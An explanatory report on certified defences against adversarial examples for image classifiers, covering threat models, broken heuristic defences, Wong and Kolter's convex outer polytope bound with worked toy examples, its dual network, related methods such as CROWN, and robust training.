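# Certified defences against adversarial examples: convex outer polytopes and denoised smoothing

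## What does it mean to prove that a classifier resists adversarial examples?

An image classifier is a program that takes in pixel values and returns a label such as "cat" or "7". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. The change is often too faint for a person to see. A certified defence is a classifier that comes with a proof that no alteration of a given input, up to some stated size, can change its answer. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas most defences have only been tested against known attacks.

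The problem of adversarial examples is older than deep learning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces it to 1988, and to 2004 attacks on linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found that they could attack neural networks effectively by computing which direction of change in the input most increases the classifier's error, then stepping that way. The MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, show a photograph of a pig that is classified as an "airliner" after imperceptible noise is added. Random noise fools a classifier only a small fraction of the time, so an attacker must search for a direction that does.

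### Scores, margins and threat models

A classifier computes a score for every class and returns the class with the highest score. The margin against a rival class is the score of the correct class minus the score of that rival. If a picture of a cat scores 5.1 for "cat" and 3.0 for "dog", the margin against "dog" is 2.1. The prediction stays correct as long as every margin is positive, so an attacker only has to push one margin below zero.

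Many of the classifiers in this literature are ReLU networks, named after the activation function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The input is z₁ = x. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values plus a constant, ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ, then replaces every negative entry with zero, zᵢ₊₁ = max(0, ẑᵢ₊₁). The last layer skips the second step, and its outputs are the scores.

A proof also needs a threat model, which is an exact statement of what the attacker may do. Usually the attacker knows every weight in the network and may add any perturbation δ whose size is at most ε. The two most common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, so an ℓ∞ attacker may alter every pixel at once, each by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length √(Σδᵢ²) of the perturbation, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to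 the others.

Pixel values come in 256 levels, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so one level is 1/255. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 perturbation of 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

Three datasets recur in this report. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle at 32 × 32 pixels. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, which classifiers usually process at 224 × 224 pixels.

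The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels × 3 colour channels), so shifting all of them by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. Shifting every value of an ImageNet image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. A proof for ℓ2 radius 0.5 therefore leaves out most of the perturbations an ℓ∞ attacker can make, although it does cover changing a single value by 127 levels, which the ℓ∞ budget does not allow. Neither norm covers a rotated image or the printed eyeglass frames that have fooled face recognition.

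### The record of heuristic defences

Most defences of the 2010s were heuristic. Their designers attacked their own classifiers and reported the accuracy that remained. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, compare the resulting succession of defences and attacks to an "arms race". An attack published in 2017 broke defensive distillation, a training method from 2016, and attacks also broke methods for detecting adversarial inputs.

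In the best-known episode, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They released their attacks in February, before the conference met. Seven of the defences relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. Standard attacks follow the gradient to find adversarial examples. These defences made the gradient unusable with a non-differentiable step, randomness, or a computation so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded, so the attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed.

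Some of the defences put a clean-up step g in front of the classifier, and g had no useful derivative. But a clean-up step barely changes an image, so g(x) ≈ x. Athalye and colleagues therefore ran g as normal in the forward direction and treated it as the identity function when they computed the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack. Their attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Four of them, tested on their own, ended at 0% accuracy.

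Designers then began to test against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the particular defence. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen more published defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. By 2025, later analysis had shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well language models can break such defences.

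Some heuristic defences do work. Adversarial training attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it the correct labels for the altered images. It was among the nine ICLR defences, did not depend on obfuscated gradients, and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of roughly 8/255. It has improved a good deal since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, at the same budget.

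Still, the 75.28% figure covers only four attacks. Athalye and colleagues note that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Failed attacks cannot show this, however many there are.

### Certificates, and how attacks complement them

A certificate is a proof, for a single input x, that the classifier's prediction is constant over the whole threat model. In their survey *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) state the task as finding the smallest value, over all permitted δ, of the margin at x + δ for each rival class. If that value is positive for every rival class, no permitted δ can change the prediction. A positive lower bound on each minimum is enough to prove this, so the exact minimum need not be found.

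A verifier is a program that issues certificates. It is sound if it never certifies a vulnerable input, and only a sound verifier's certificates are proofs. A complete verifier also certifies every robust input, so any input it fails to certify has an adversarial example. An incomplete verifier may fail to certify an input because the input is vulnerable or because the verifier's bound is too loose, and the user can't tell which.

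Guarantees also differ in strength. A deterministic verifier never issues a false certificate, while a probabilistic one relies on random samples and issues a false certificate with at most a small preset probability, such as 0.1%. This probability comes from the verifier's own sampling, so the limit holds for any input fixed before the sampling, even one chosen maliciously.

A certified prediction can still be wrong, because a certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same under perturbations up to a stated size. Certified accuracy is therefore the percentage of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate at that size. Certified robust error is 100% minus certified accuracy.

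True robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which no permitted perturbation causes a mistake. Each successful attack proves one input vulnerable and each certificate proves one robust, which puts the true figure between two measurable ones:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

The middle term is usually unknown, but *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) computes it for some small networks with a complete verifier. The paper uses a small MNIST network trained by Wong and Kolter's method for ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞, and versions trained for larger budgets. The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the perturbation back inside the budget after each one. The figures are error rates, so the order of the inequality is reversed.

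| ε (ℓ∞) | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact robust error | Certified robust error, Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At ε = 0.1, PGD fooled the network on 411 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, while 438 were actually vulnerable and 582 lacked a certificate. The attack therefore missed 27 vulnerable images, and the bound failed to certify 144 robust ones. Both gaps widen as ε grows, and at ε = 0.4 a strong attack understates the error by almost ten percentage points.

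These networks were trained to make the bound tight. For an ordinary MNIST network with 1.07% clean error, Wong and Kolter report 81.68% error under PGD and a certified upper bound of 100% on the error. Most of the images were vulnerable to attack, but the bound certified none of the rest.

### The linear certificate

For one kind of classifier the proof takes a few lines. A two-class linear classifier computes s(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights, and answers according to the sign of s(x). Suppose s(x) is positive. A perturbation δ changes the score by exactly w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is never below −‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the length of w. Hence

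s(x + δ) ≥ s(x) − ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂

and the right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖₂ < s(x)/‖w‖₂. The negative case is the mirror image. So no perturbation of ℓ2 size below |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂ can change the answer.

This radius is also the largest possible, because the perturbation δ = −(s(x)/‖w‖₂²)w has exactly that length and reaches the boundary, where the score is zero. For a linear classifier, the best certified radius therefore equals the length of the shortest attack. Purdue University's lecture *Min-Distance Attacks* uses the same geometry, finding the closest point on a plane, from the attacker's side.

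Under ℓ∞ the attacker may change every entry by up to ε, and changing entry i lowers the score by at most ε|wᵢ|. Setting δᵢ = −ε·sign(wᵢ) gives the maximum drop for every entry at once. Mądry and colleagues explain this in their notes, with the signs reversed. The largest total drop is ε times the ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ = Σ|wᵢ|, so the certified radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₁.

For example, if w = (3, 4), b = −3 and x = (3, 1), the score is 9 + 4 − 3 = 10. The length of w is 5 and its ℓ1 norm is 7, so the ℓ2 radius is 10/5 = 2 and the ℓ∞ radius is 10/7 ≈ 1.43. With more than two classes, the same formulas apply to the difference between the correct class's weights and those of each other class, and the radius is the smallest of the results.

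The ℓ1 norm also helps explain why faint perturbations do so much damage. Suppose a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights, each +0.01 or −0.01. Changing one input value from fully dark to fully bright moves the score by only 0.01. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 aligned with the signs of the weights moves it by their ℓ1 norm times 8/255, which is 30.72 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96, about as much as 96 such changes combined.

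### Why a deep network has no such formula

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. As long as the same neurons stay on (positive input) and the same ones stay off, the scores are a linear function of the image, and the formula above applies. But a perturbation can switch neurons on or off. For example, suppose a network with a single input x has margin m(x) = 1 − 2·max(0, x − 0.5). At x = 0 the neuron is off and the slope is zero, so the linear formula puts the boundary infinitely far away, even though the margin falls to zero at x = 1. The zero slope also means that a gradient attack starting from x = 0 has no direction to follow.

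A neuron is unstable if its input can be either positive or negative within the threat model, and k unstable neurons allow up to 2ᵏ on–off patterns. In the MNIST network for ε = 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues found an average of 121 unstable neurons per image out of 4,804, which allows more than 10³⁶ patterns. Their solver ruled out nearly all of these early and took about 3.5 seconds per image. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture had an average of 546 unstable neurons, and the solver took an average of 136 seconds per image.

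Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so as far as anyone knows, no method can do it efficiently for every network. Li and colleagues add that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can guarantee even a constant fraction of the true robust radius. Practical methods therefore have to make trade-offs.

One approach leaves the network unchanged and encloses all the outputs that perturbed inputs can produce in a simpler, convex region. The guarantee is deterministic but incomplete, and it is useful only if the region is not much larger than the set of outputs it encloses. The other approach, smoothing, replaces the network with a majority vote of its predictions on many noisy copies of the input. This guarantee follows from the noise and the vote for any underlying network, but it holds with high probability rather than certainty. Smoothing gave Cohen and colleagues 49% certified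 accuracy on ImageNet at ℓ2 radius 0.5, when no other certified defence worked on images of that size.

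## How does a convex outer polytope bound every possible attack?

In 2017 Wong and Kolter released a method that builds a convex region around a ReLU network's possible outputs under ℓ∞ perturbations and uses it to compute a guaranteed lower bound on each margin. The computation needs only passes through a modified copy of the network, not optimisation software.

A toy network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show every step. The input is x = (1, 0) and ε is 1, so an attacker can move x₁ anywhere between 0 and 2, and x₂ anywhere between −1 and 1. (Real pixel values and budgets are much smaller; these numbers keep the arithmetic easy.) The hidden neurons receive h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. There is one rival class, and the margin against it is

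m = ReLU(h₁) − ReLU(h₂) + 2.5

At the original input, both neurons receive 1, the two ReLU terms cancel, and the margin is 2.5. Can the attacker push it below zero?

For a network this small, a short argument gives the exact minimum margin. Raising the input of a ReLU raises its output by at most the same amount. Since h₂ − h₁ = −2x₂, which is never more than 2, ReLU(h₂) exceeds ReLU(h₁) by at most 2. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, and it equals 0.5 at the perturbed input (1, −1). This argument relies on a chance cancellation between two neurons. Wong and Kolter's method has to work without one, and its bound can be compared with the true minimum of 0.5.

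### The adversarial polytope

Let f(x) be the list of scores that the network computes for input x. Wong and Kolter define the adversarial polytope as the set of all score lists that a permitted perturbation can produce:

Z(x) = { f(x + δ) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

The attacker can succeed only if some margin is zero or negative somewhere in Z(x), so the task is to find the lowest margin in that set.

This is hard because the adversarial polytope, despite its name, usually isn't convex. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two outputs, x itself and ReLU(x). Its outputs trace a bent line from (−1, 0) through (0, 0) to (1, 1), and no input produces the midpoint of the two ends, (0, 0.5). A deep network bends its outputs like this at every unstable neuron. A search for the lowest margin can then stop at a local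 minimum that isn't the lowest one, and so miss an adversarial example.

A linear function such as a margin has no such false minima on a convex set. Wong and Kolter therefore replace Z(x) with a larger convex set that contains it, the convex outer polytope. The minimum margin over the polytope is a lower bound on the minimum over Z(x), so if it is positive, the margin is positive everywhere in Z(x). A point with a negative margin in the polytope doesn't prove that an attack exists, because the point may lie outside Z(x), where no allowed perturbation of x can produce it.

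### The triangle relaxation

Only the ReLUs in the network are nonlinear, so only they need replacing. Suppose a ReLU has input ẑ and output z, and ẑ provably stays between a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u for every permitted perturbation. The ReLU is already linear over this range in two cases. If ℓ is at least zero, the neuron is always on and z = ẑ. If u is at most zero, it is always off and z = 0.

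An unstable neuron has ℓ below zero and u above it. Plotted against each other, its possible inputs and outputs form a bent line that runs flat from (ℓ, 0) to (0, 0) and then climbs to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains this line is the triangle with those three corners, which three inequalities describe:

z ≥ 0

z ≥ ẑ

z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

The last inequality keeps z on or below the chord, the straight line from (ℓ, 0) to (u, u). In the toy network both neurons range from −1 to 3, so the inequality is z ≤ ¾(ẑ + 1). When ẑ is 2, a real ReLU outputs 2, but the triangle allows anything from 2 to 2.25. When ẑ is 0, the triangle allows anything from 0 to 0.75.

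The gap is widest at ẑ = 0, where it equals u|ℓ|/(u − ℓ), so it is small for a neuron that is barely unstable. With ℓ = −0.1 and u = 3, for example, the widest gap is about 0.1.

The triangle comes from *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017), which uses it to speed up an exact verifier. Ehlers's program searches through the on–off patterns of the neurons. Before each new guess, it checks whether the linear inequalities still have a solution given the guesses so far. If they don't, it discards every pattern that continues from those guesses. Wong and Kolter used the triangles without the search, giving up completeness for a bound fast enough to compute repeatedly during training.

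### The linear program

With a triangle in place of every unstable ReLU, the whole network becomes a list of linear equations and inequalities. Minimising a linear quantity under such constraints is a linear program, a standard problem for which efficient algorithms exist. The unknowns are the values of all the inputs and neurons, and the constraints are:

- Each input value lies within ε of its original value.
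- Each layer's weighted sums follow the network's equations, ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ.
- Each stable neuron satisfies z = ẑ if it is always on, or z = 0 if it is always off.
- Each unstable neuron satisfies its three triangle inequalities.

Each program minimises the margin cᵀẑₖ, where ẑₖ is the list of scores and c is a vector with +1 for the correct class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere. Each rival needs its own program, so a ten-class problem needs nine programs per image.

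A positive minimum margin for every rival proves that no permitted perturbation can make a rival win, however the attacker finds it. If one did, the neuron values from running the real network on the perturbed image would satisfy all the program's constraints, because each ReLU's actual input and output lie within its triangle. Those values would also give a margin of zero or less, so the program's minimum for that rival could not be positive.

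In the toy network, write r₁ and r₂ for the relaxed outputs of the two neurons. The program minimises r₁ − r₂ + 2.5, so it sets r₁ as low and r₂ as high as the triangles allow. The minimum is at the input (1, −1), where h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2. There r₁ is 0 and r₂ is on its chord at 2.25, which gives

0 − 2.25 + 2.5 = 0.25

A real ReLU would output 2 instead of 2.25, and the true margin at this input is 0.5. The relaxation underestimates the margin by 0.25, but the result is still positive, so the input is certified. If the constant were 2.2 instead of 2.5, the true minimum would be 0.2 and the program's minimum would be −0.05. The input would still be robust, but the method could not certify it.

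The same test works on new images whose correct label is unknown. Wong and Kolter replace the correct class with the predicted one and flag any image for which some minimum is not positive. Suppose an attacker moves a correctly classified image x* by at most ε to a misclassified image x. Then x* is also within ε of x, and the network labels the two differently, so x cannot have a certificate. The test therefore flags every such adversarial example, along with some harmless images.

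### Weak duality

A linear program with one unknown per neuron is too slow to solve for every image and every rival class. Wong and Kolter avoid solving it by using weak duality, which lets them prove a lower bound on the minimum by multiplying the constraints by non-negative numbers and adding them up.

In the toy network, the lower edges of the first neuron's triangle are r₁ ≥ h₁ and r₁ ≥ 0. Three quarters of r₁ ≥ h₁ plus one quarter of r₁ ≥ 0 gives r₁ ≥ ¾h₁. The second neuron's chord gives −r₂ ≥ −¾(h₂ + 1). Adding the two, together with the constant 2.5, gives

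r₁ − r₂ + 2.5 ≥ ¾h₁ − ¾h₂ − ¾ + 2.5 = 1.5x₂ + 1.75

Since x₂ is at least −1, the right-hand side is at least 0.25. This proves that the margin is also at least 0.25, without solving the linear program.

Multipliers other than ¾ and ¼ also give valid lower bounds. Putting all the weight on r₁ ≥ 0 gives −0.5, and putting it all on r₁ ≥ h₁ gives 0, but neither bound certifies the input. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the highest lower bound, and any multipliers that satisfy its constraints are a feasible dual solution. Every feasible solution gives a valid lower bound, so a verifier can choose the multipliers by a quick rule and the bound is still proven.

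For a linear program, the best multipliers give exactly the program's minimum, so using the dual does not loosen the bound. In the toy example, the bound of 0.25 equals that minimum.

### The dual network

In a deep network, the multipliers of one layer constrain those of the layer before it. Wong and Kolter's central result is that these constraints have the form of a second network, which runs backwards from the scores to the input. Running this second network is almost the same computation as backpropagation, the standard procedure for finding how each part of a network affects its output.

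Write [a]₊ for a if a is positive and 0 otherwise, and [a]₋ for the size of a if a is negative and 0 otherwise. The dual network starts from νₖ = −c. To pass back through a layer of weights, it computes

ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀνᵢ₊₁

where Wᵢᵀ is the transpose of Wᵢ, meaning the same weights applied in the opposite direction. To pass back through a ReLU, it applies one of three rules:

- Always off: ν = 0.
- Always on: ν = ν̂.
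- Unstable: ν = (u/(u − ℓ))[ν̂]₊ − α[ν̂]₋, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

Ordinary backpropagation multiplies by 0 if the neuron is off for the given image and by 1 if it is on. An unstable neuron can be off for some perturbations the threat model allows and on for others, so the dual network multiplies by a fraction.

When ν̂ is positive, the margin falls as the neuron's output rises, so the worst case is a high output. The chord, with slope u/(u − ℓ), limits how high the output can go. When ν̂ is negative, the margin falls as the output falls, and the bound z ≥ αẑ limits how low it can go. This bound is a weighted average of z ≥ ẑ, with weight α, and z ≥ 0, with weight 1 − α.

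Once the pass reaches the input, the lower bound on the margin is

J = −Σᵢ νᵢ₊₁ᵀbᵢ − xᵀν̂₁ − ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ ℓ[ν]₊

where the last sum runs over the unstable neurons only.

For the toy network, the backward pass takes three steps. The margin is the only output, so c = 1 and the pass starts from −1. The weights from the hidden neurons to the margin are 1 and −1, so ν̂₂ = (−1, 1). Both neurons are unstable with chord slope ¾, and setting α to ¾ as well gives ν₂ = (−0.75, 0.75). The first layer connects x₁ to both neurons with weight 1, so the x₁ entry of ν̂₁ is −0.75 + 0.75 = 0. It connects x₂ to them with weights 1 and −1, so the x₂ entry is −0.75 − 0.75 = −1.5, giving ν̂₁ = (0, −1.5).

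| Term of J | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| −Σ νᵢ₊₁ᵀbᵢ | Contribution of the network's constants | 2.5 |
| −xᵀν̂₁ | Contribution of the unaltered input | 0 |
| −ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ | Most that a perturbation can take away | −1.5 |
| Σ ℓ[ν]₊ | Cost of the chords' height above the real ReLUs | −0.75 |

The total is 2.5 − 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.25, the same as the linear program's minimum.

At ẑ = 0 a real ReLU outputs 0, but the chord allows −uℓ/(u − ℓ), which is 0.75 here. The last term of J subtracts this height, multiplied by ν̂, for each unstable neuron whose output the attacker wants to raise. The second neuron has ν̂ = 1, so J subtracts 0.75 for it. J subtracts nothing for the first neuron, because the attacker wants its output low and every line z = αẑ passes through zero.

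The backward pass constructs the function 1.5x₂ + 1.75 from the duality argument, with coefficients −ν̂₁ = (0, 1.5). This linear function of the input never exceeds the true margin inside the threat model. The term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ is the ℓ∞ formula for linear classifiers, applied to this linear substitute for the deep network.

### The choice of slope

The dual network has one free number, α, for each unstable neuron. Wong and Kolter could have optimised these numbers, but they set each one to u/(u − ℓ), the slope of the chord. Each unstable neuron then multiplies ν̂ by the same fraction whatever its sign, so the whole backward pass is linear and one set of matrix products can be used for every rival class and every neuron.

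With this choice, the lines above and below each unstable ReLU are parallel. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, calls this a parallelogram relaxation. Fast-Lin, an algorithm that other researchers published in 2018, pushes the same pair of lines through the network without using duality. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, show that the two methods compute the same bound.

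Later methods keep the chord and change the lower line. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents CROWN, which uses slope 1 if u ≥ |ℓ| and slope 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. DeepPoly, from *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019), also picks whichever of the two lines leaves less area. It discards the triangle's other lower edge because keeping both could make the number of constraints grow rapidly from layer to layer.

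The new slopes usually increase the certified radius. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on 100 random test images per network, with a random rival class for each image. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average certified ℓ∞ radius rose 21%, from 0.0082 to 0.0100. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, it rose 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, which is less than half of one pixel level and far below the usual budget of eight levels.

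The smallest area doesn't always give the best bound either. Both toy neurons have u = 3 and |ℓ| = 1, so CROWN and DeepPoly would use slope 1 for the first neuron's lower line. The bound is then 0, and they fail to certify an input that Wong and Kolter's fixed slope certifies. The best slope depends on what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output. When the first neuron's lower line and the second neuron's upper line both have slope ¾, the effects of x₁ cancel, as they do in the real network when both neurons are on. If the first neuron's lower line has slope 1 instead, a quarter of x₁ is left over, and the attacker can exploit it.

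CROWN also works for activation functions other than ReLU, such as tanh and the sigmoid. It bounds each of these smooth curves with one straight line above and another below, then applies the same layer-by-layer argument.

### Activation bounds, layer by layer

So far ℓ and u have been given, but the method has to compute bounds that hold for every permitted perturbation. This is easy for the first hidden layer, where, as with a linear classifier, an ℓ∞ attacker can move a neuron's input by at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of its weights. Both toy neurons receive 1 at the unaltered input and have weights with an ℓ1 norm of 2, so their inputs range from −1 to 3.

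Wong and Kolter reuse J to bound the inputs to neurons in deeper layers. They treat a neuron's input as if it were the final output of a shorter network and compute a lower bound for it, then repeat the computation on its negative to get the upper bound. Computing J requires only the ranges of earlier layers, so the algorithm finds the ranges one layer at a time, from layer two up to the scores.

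To see why tight ranges matter, suppose the toy quantity m is the input of a neuron in a second hidden layer instead of the final margin. Its true range is 0.5 to 4.5. J gives a lower bound of 0.25, and the matching upper bound is 2.5 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 4.75. Since the lower bound is positive, the neuron is always on and needs no triangle. A cruder method that let each ReLU output vary independently between 0 and 3 would give a range of −0.5 to 5.5. It would treat the neuron as unstable and add an unnecessary triangle, with a gap of up to 0.46.

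In deep networks, the outer polytope gives much tighter bounds than crude intervals. Wong and Kolter tested a random network with two inputs, two outputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons each. For a small perturbation, the first output's true range was 1.81 to 1.85. The outer polytope matched this closely, while crude intervals gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47.

Solving two linear programs for every neuron gives the tightest possible ranges under the triangle relaxation. Ehlers does this, starting from intervals and solving the programs again as the ranges shrink, but it takes too much computation for larger networks. Salman and colleagues solved all these programs exactly for a set of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

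### How the bound changes with ε

A larger ε loosens the bound because more neurons become unstable and the triangles of those already unstable grow. In their plots of random networks, Wong and Kolter found that the outer polytope matched the true one extremely closely when ε was small and became much looser as they increased ε from 0.05 to 0.25.

The toy network behaves the same way. Its true minimum margin is 2.5 − 2ε. Up to ε = 0.5, both neurons are always on, so there are no triangles and the bound is exact. The bound is 0.25 below the true minimum at ε = 1 and 0.3 below it at ε = 1.25.

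Since the certificate only gets harder to obtain as ε grows, a verifier can also search for the largest ε that still has one. For the toy input this is about 1.11, while the true distance to the decision boundary is 1.25. Zhang and colleagues search by repeated halving, recomputing all the activation bounds at each trial value. Wong and Kolter use Newton's method, which needs five or six steps per MNIST image. On an ordinarily trained MNIST network, they could certify correctly classified images only up to an ε of about 0.007, less than two pixel levels.

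### Other norms

The ℓ∞ norm appears only in the input constraint, so adapting the method to another norm takes one substitution. If the attacker's perturbation has an ℓp norm of at most ε, the term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁ becomes ε‖ν̂₁‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm and gives the most a linear function can change when the input moves by one unit in the ℓp norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and ℓ2 is its own dual, which is why ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖₂ appear in the two formulas for linear classifiers.

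The activation bounds change as well. Suppose the toy attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1. The weights of each hidden neuron have ℓ2 length √2, so the neurons now range from 1 − √2 ≈ −0.41 to 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. The chord's slope rises to about 0.854 and ν̂₁ becomes (0, −1.707). The bound is then

2.5 − 1.707 − 0.354 ≈ 0.44

The true minimum is still 0.5, because the input (1, −1) is one unit away in the ℓ2 norm too. The bound is tighter than before because the ℓ2 attacker cannot push the neurons as far below zero.

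### The cost

If the activation bounds are known, bounding a margin takes one backward pass, about as much work as one step of backpropagation. Most of the computation goes into the activation bounds, since every neuron in every hidden layer needs its own value of J.

Some parts of J still take little computation. The constants and the unaltered input enter through plain sums, so the algorithm can compute these terms for a whole layer by sending a single vector forward through the network. The term ‖ν̂₁‖₁ adds up absolute values, so the algorithm needs each input's coefficient separately. In the toy network, summing the effects of x₁ and x₂ first would let positive and negative coefficients cancel and understate the attacker's strength. Wong and Kolter therefore send one vector through the network for every input dimension. The chord term Σ ℓ[ν]₊ also discards some values according to their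 sign, and it requires another pass for every unstable neuron, starting from that neuron's layer.

An MNIST image has 784 input values, so it needs 784 passes plus one for each unstable neuron. A CIFAR-10 image needs at least 3,072. An ImageNet image at 224 × 224 pixels would need more than 150,000, and Wong and Kolter call their method "completely infeasible" at that scale.

Each pass also takes more computation in a larger network. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) say that total computation grows quadratically with the number of hidden units, because doubling the units can double both the number of passes and the computation per pass. Computation grows faster still in fully connected layers, where doubling the width quadruples the number of weights. For a network of m such layers with n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues give CROWN's running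 time as proportional to m²n³.

This growth is far slower than the exponential worst case of exact verification. CROWN took an average of 17 seconds per image on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, using one processor core. That is too slow for training, which repeats the computation many times for every image, so Wong and colleagues replaced the exact sums with estimates from a small number of random vectors. Computation time then grows linearly with the number of hidden units.

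## How is a network trained so that the polytope bound proves something?

The polytope bound proves almost nothing about an ordinarily trained network. At ε = 0.1, it certified none of the test images for Wong and Kolter's standard MNIST network. Standard training does nothing to keep neurons stable, so a perturbation of 0.1 leaves many of them unstable, and the slack from their triangles builds up from layer to layer.

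Sometimes the bound even takes too much memory to compute. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) describes training an MNIST network with Wong and Kolter's method for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) after its ordinary training. Computing certificates at ε = 0.1 took too much memory until epoch 32. This fits the fact that the computation grows with the number of unstable neurons, since each one requires a separate pass through the network.

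Wong and Kolter train the network on the bound itself. Training can then move the decision boundary away from the images and reshape the network so that the bound is tight.

### The robust loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the correct class scores badly against its rivals. The usual choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss. In terms of the margins mⱼ against each rival class j, it is

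L = log(1 + Σⱼ e^(−mⱼ))

Robust optimisation replaces the loss at each training image with the worst loss that a permitted perturbation can cause. With θ for the network's weights, the task becomes

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max { L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

Finding the inner maximum exactly is about as hard as exact verification, so practical methods estimate it. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst perturbation its attack finds. As Tjeng and colleagues point out, this loss is a lower bound on the true maximum, so it may be low only because the attack was weak. Wong and Kolter minimise an upper bound, which they call the robust loss, so a low value means the true maximum is also low.

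Their Theorem 2 says that putting the dual bounds Jⱼ in place of the margins gives such an upper bound:

worst-case loss ≤ log(1 + Σⱼ e^(−Jⱼ))

The proof starts by subtracting the correct class's score from every score, which leaves the loss unchanged and turns each rival's score into −mⱼ. The loss rises whenever any −mⱼ rises, so it can't exceed its value when every margin is at its own minimum. Since Jⱼ is never above the minimum of mⱼ, replacing each mⱼ with Jⱼ gives an upper bound on the loss. The theorem holds for any loss with these two properties, including the hinge loss.

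In the toy network from the previous section, the margin is 2.5 at the original input and 0.5 at the worst permitted input, and the bound guarantees at least 0.25 for every permitted input. The corresponding losses are 0.079, 0.474 and 0.576. With only one rival class, the gap between the bound and the true worst case comes entirely from the triangles. Having several rivals can widen the gap, because the robust loss allows a different perturbation against each one, and a change that makes a 4 look like a 9 will rarely make it look like a 1 as well.

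Every part of J, including the activation bounds ℓ and u, is differentiable except at isolated kinks like the one in the ReLU. Standard software can therefore compute how each weight affects the robust loss and adjust the weights by gradient descent.

This can tighten the bound even when the true worst case stays the same. If training adds 1 to the input of both toy neurons, their ranges move from between −1 and 3 to between 0 and 4, so both are always on and need no triangles. The margin at the original input is still 2.5 and the true minimum is still 0.5, but the bound rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the robust loss falls to 0.474.

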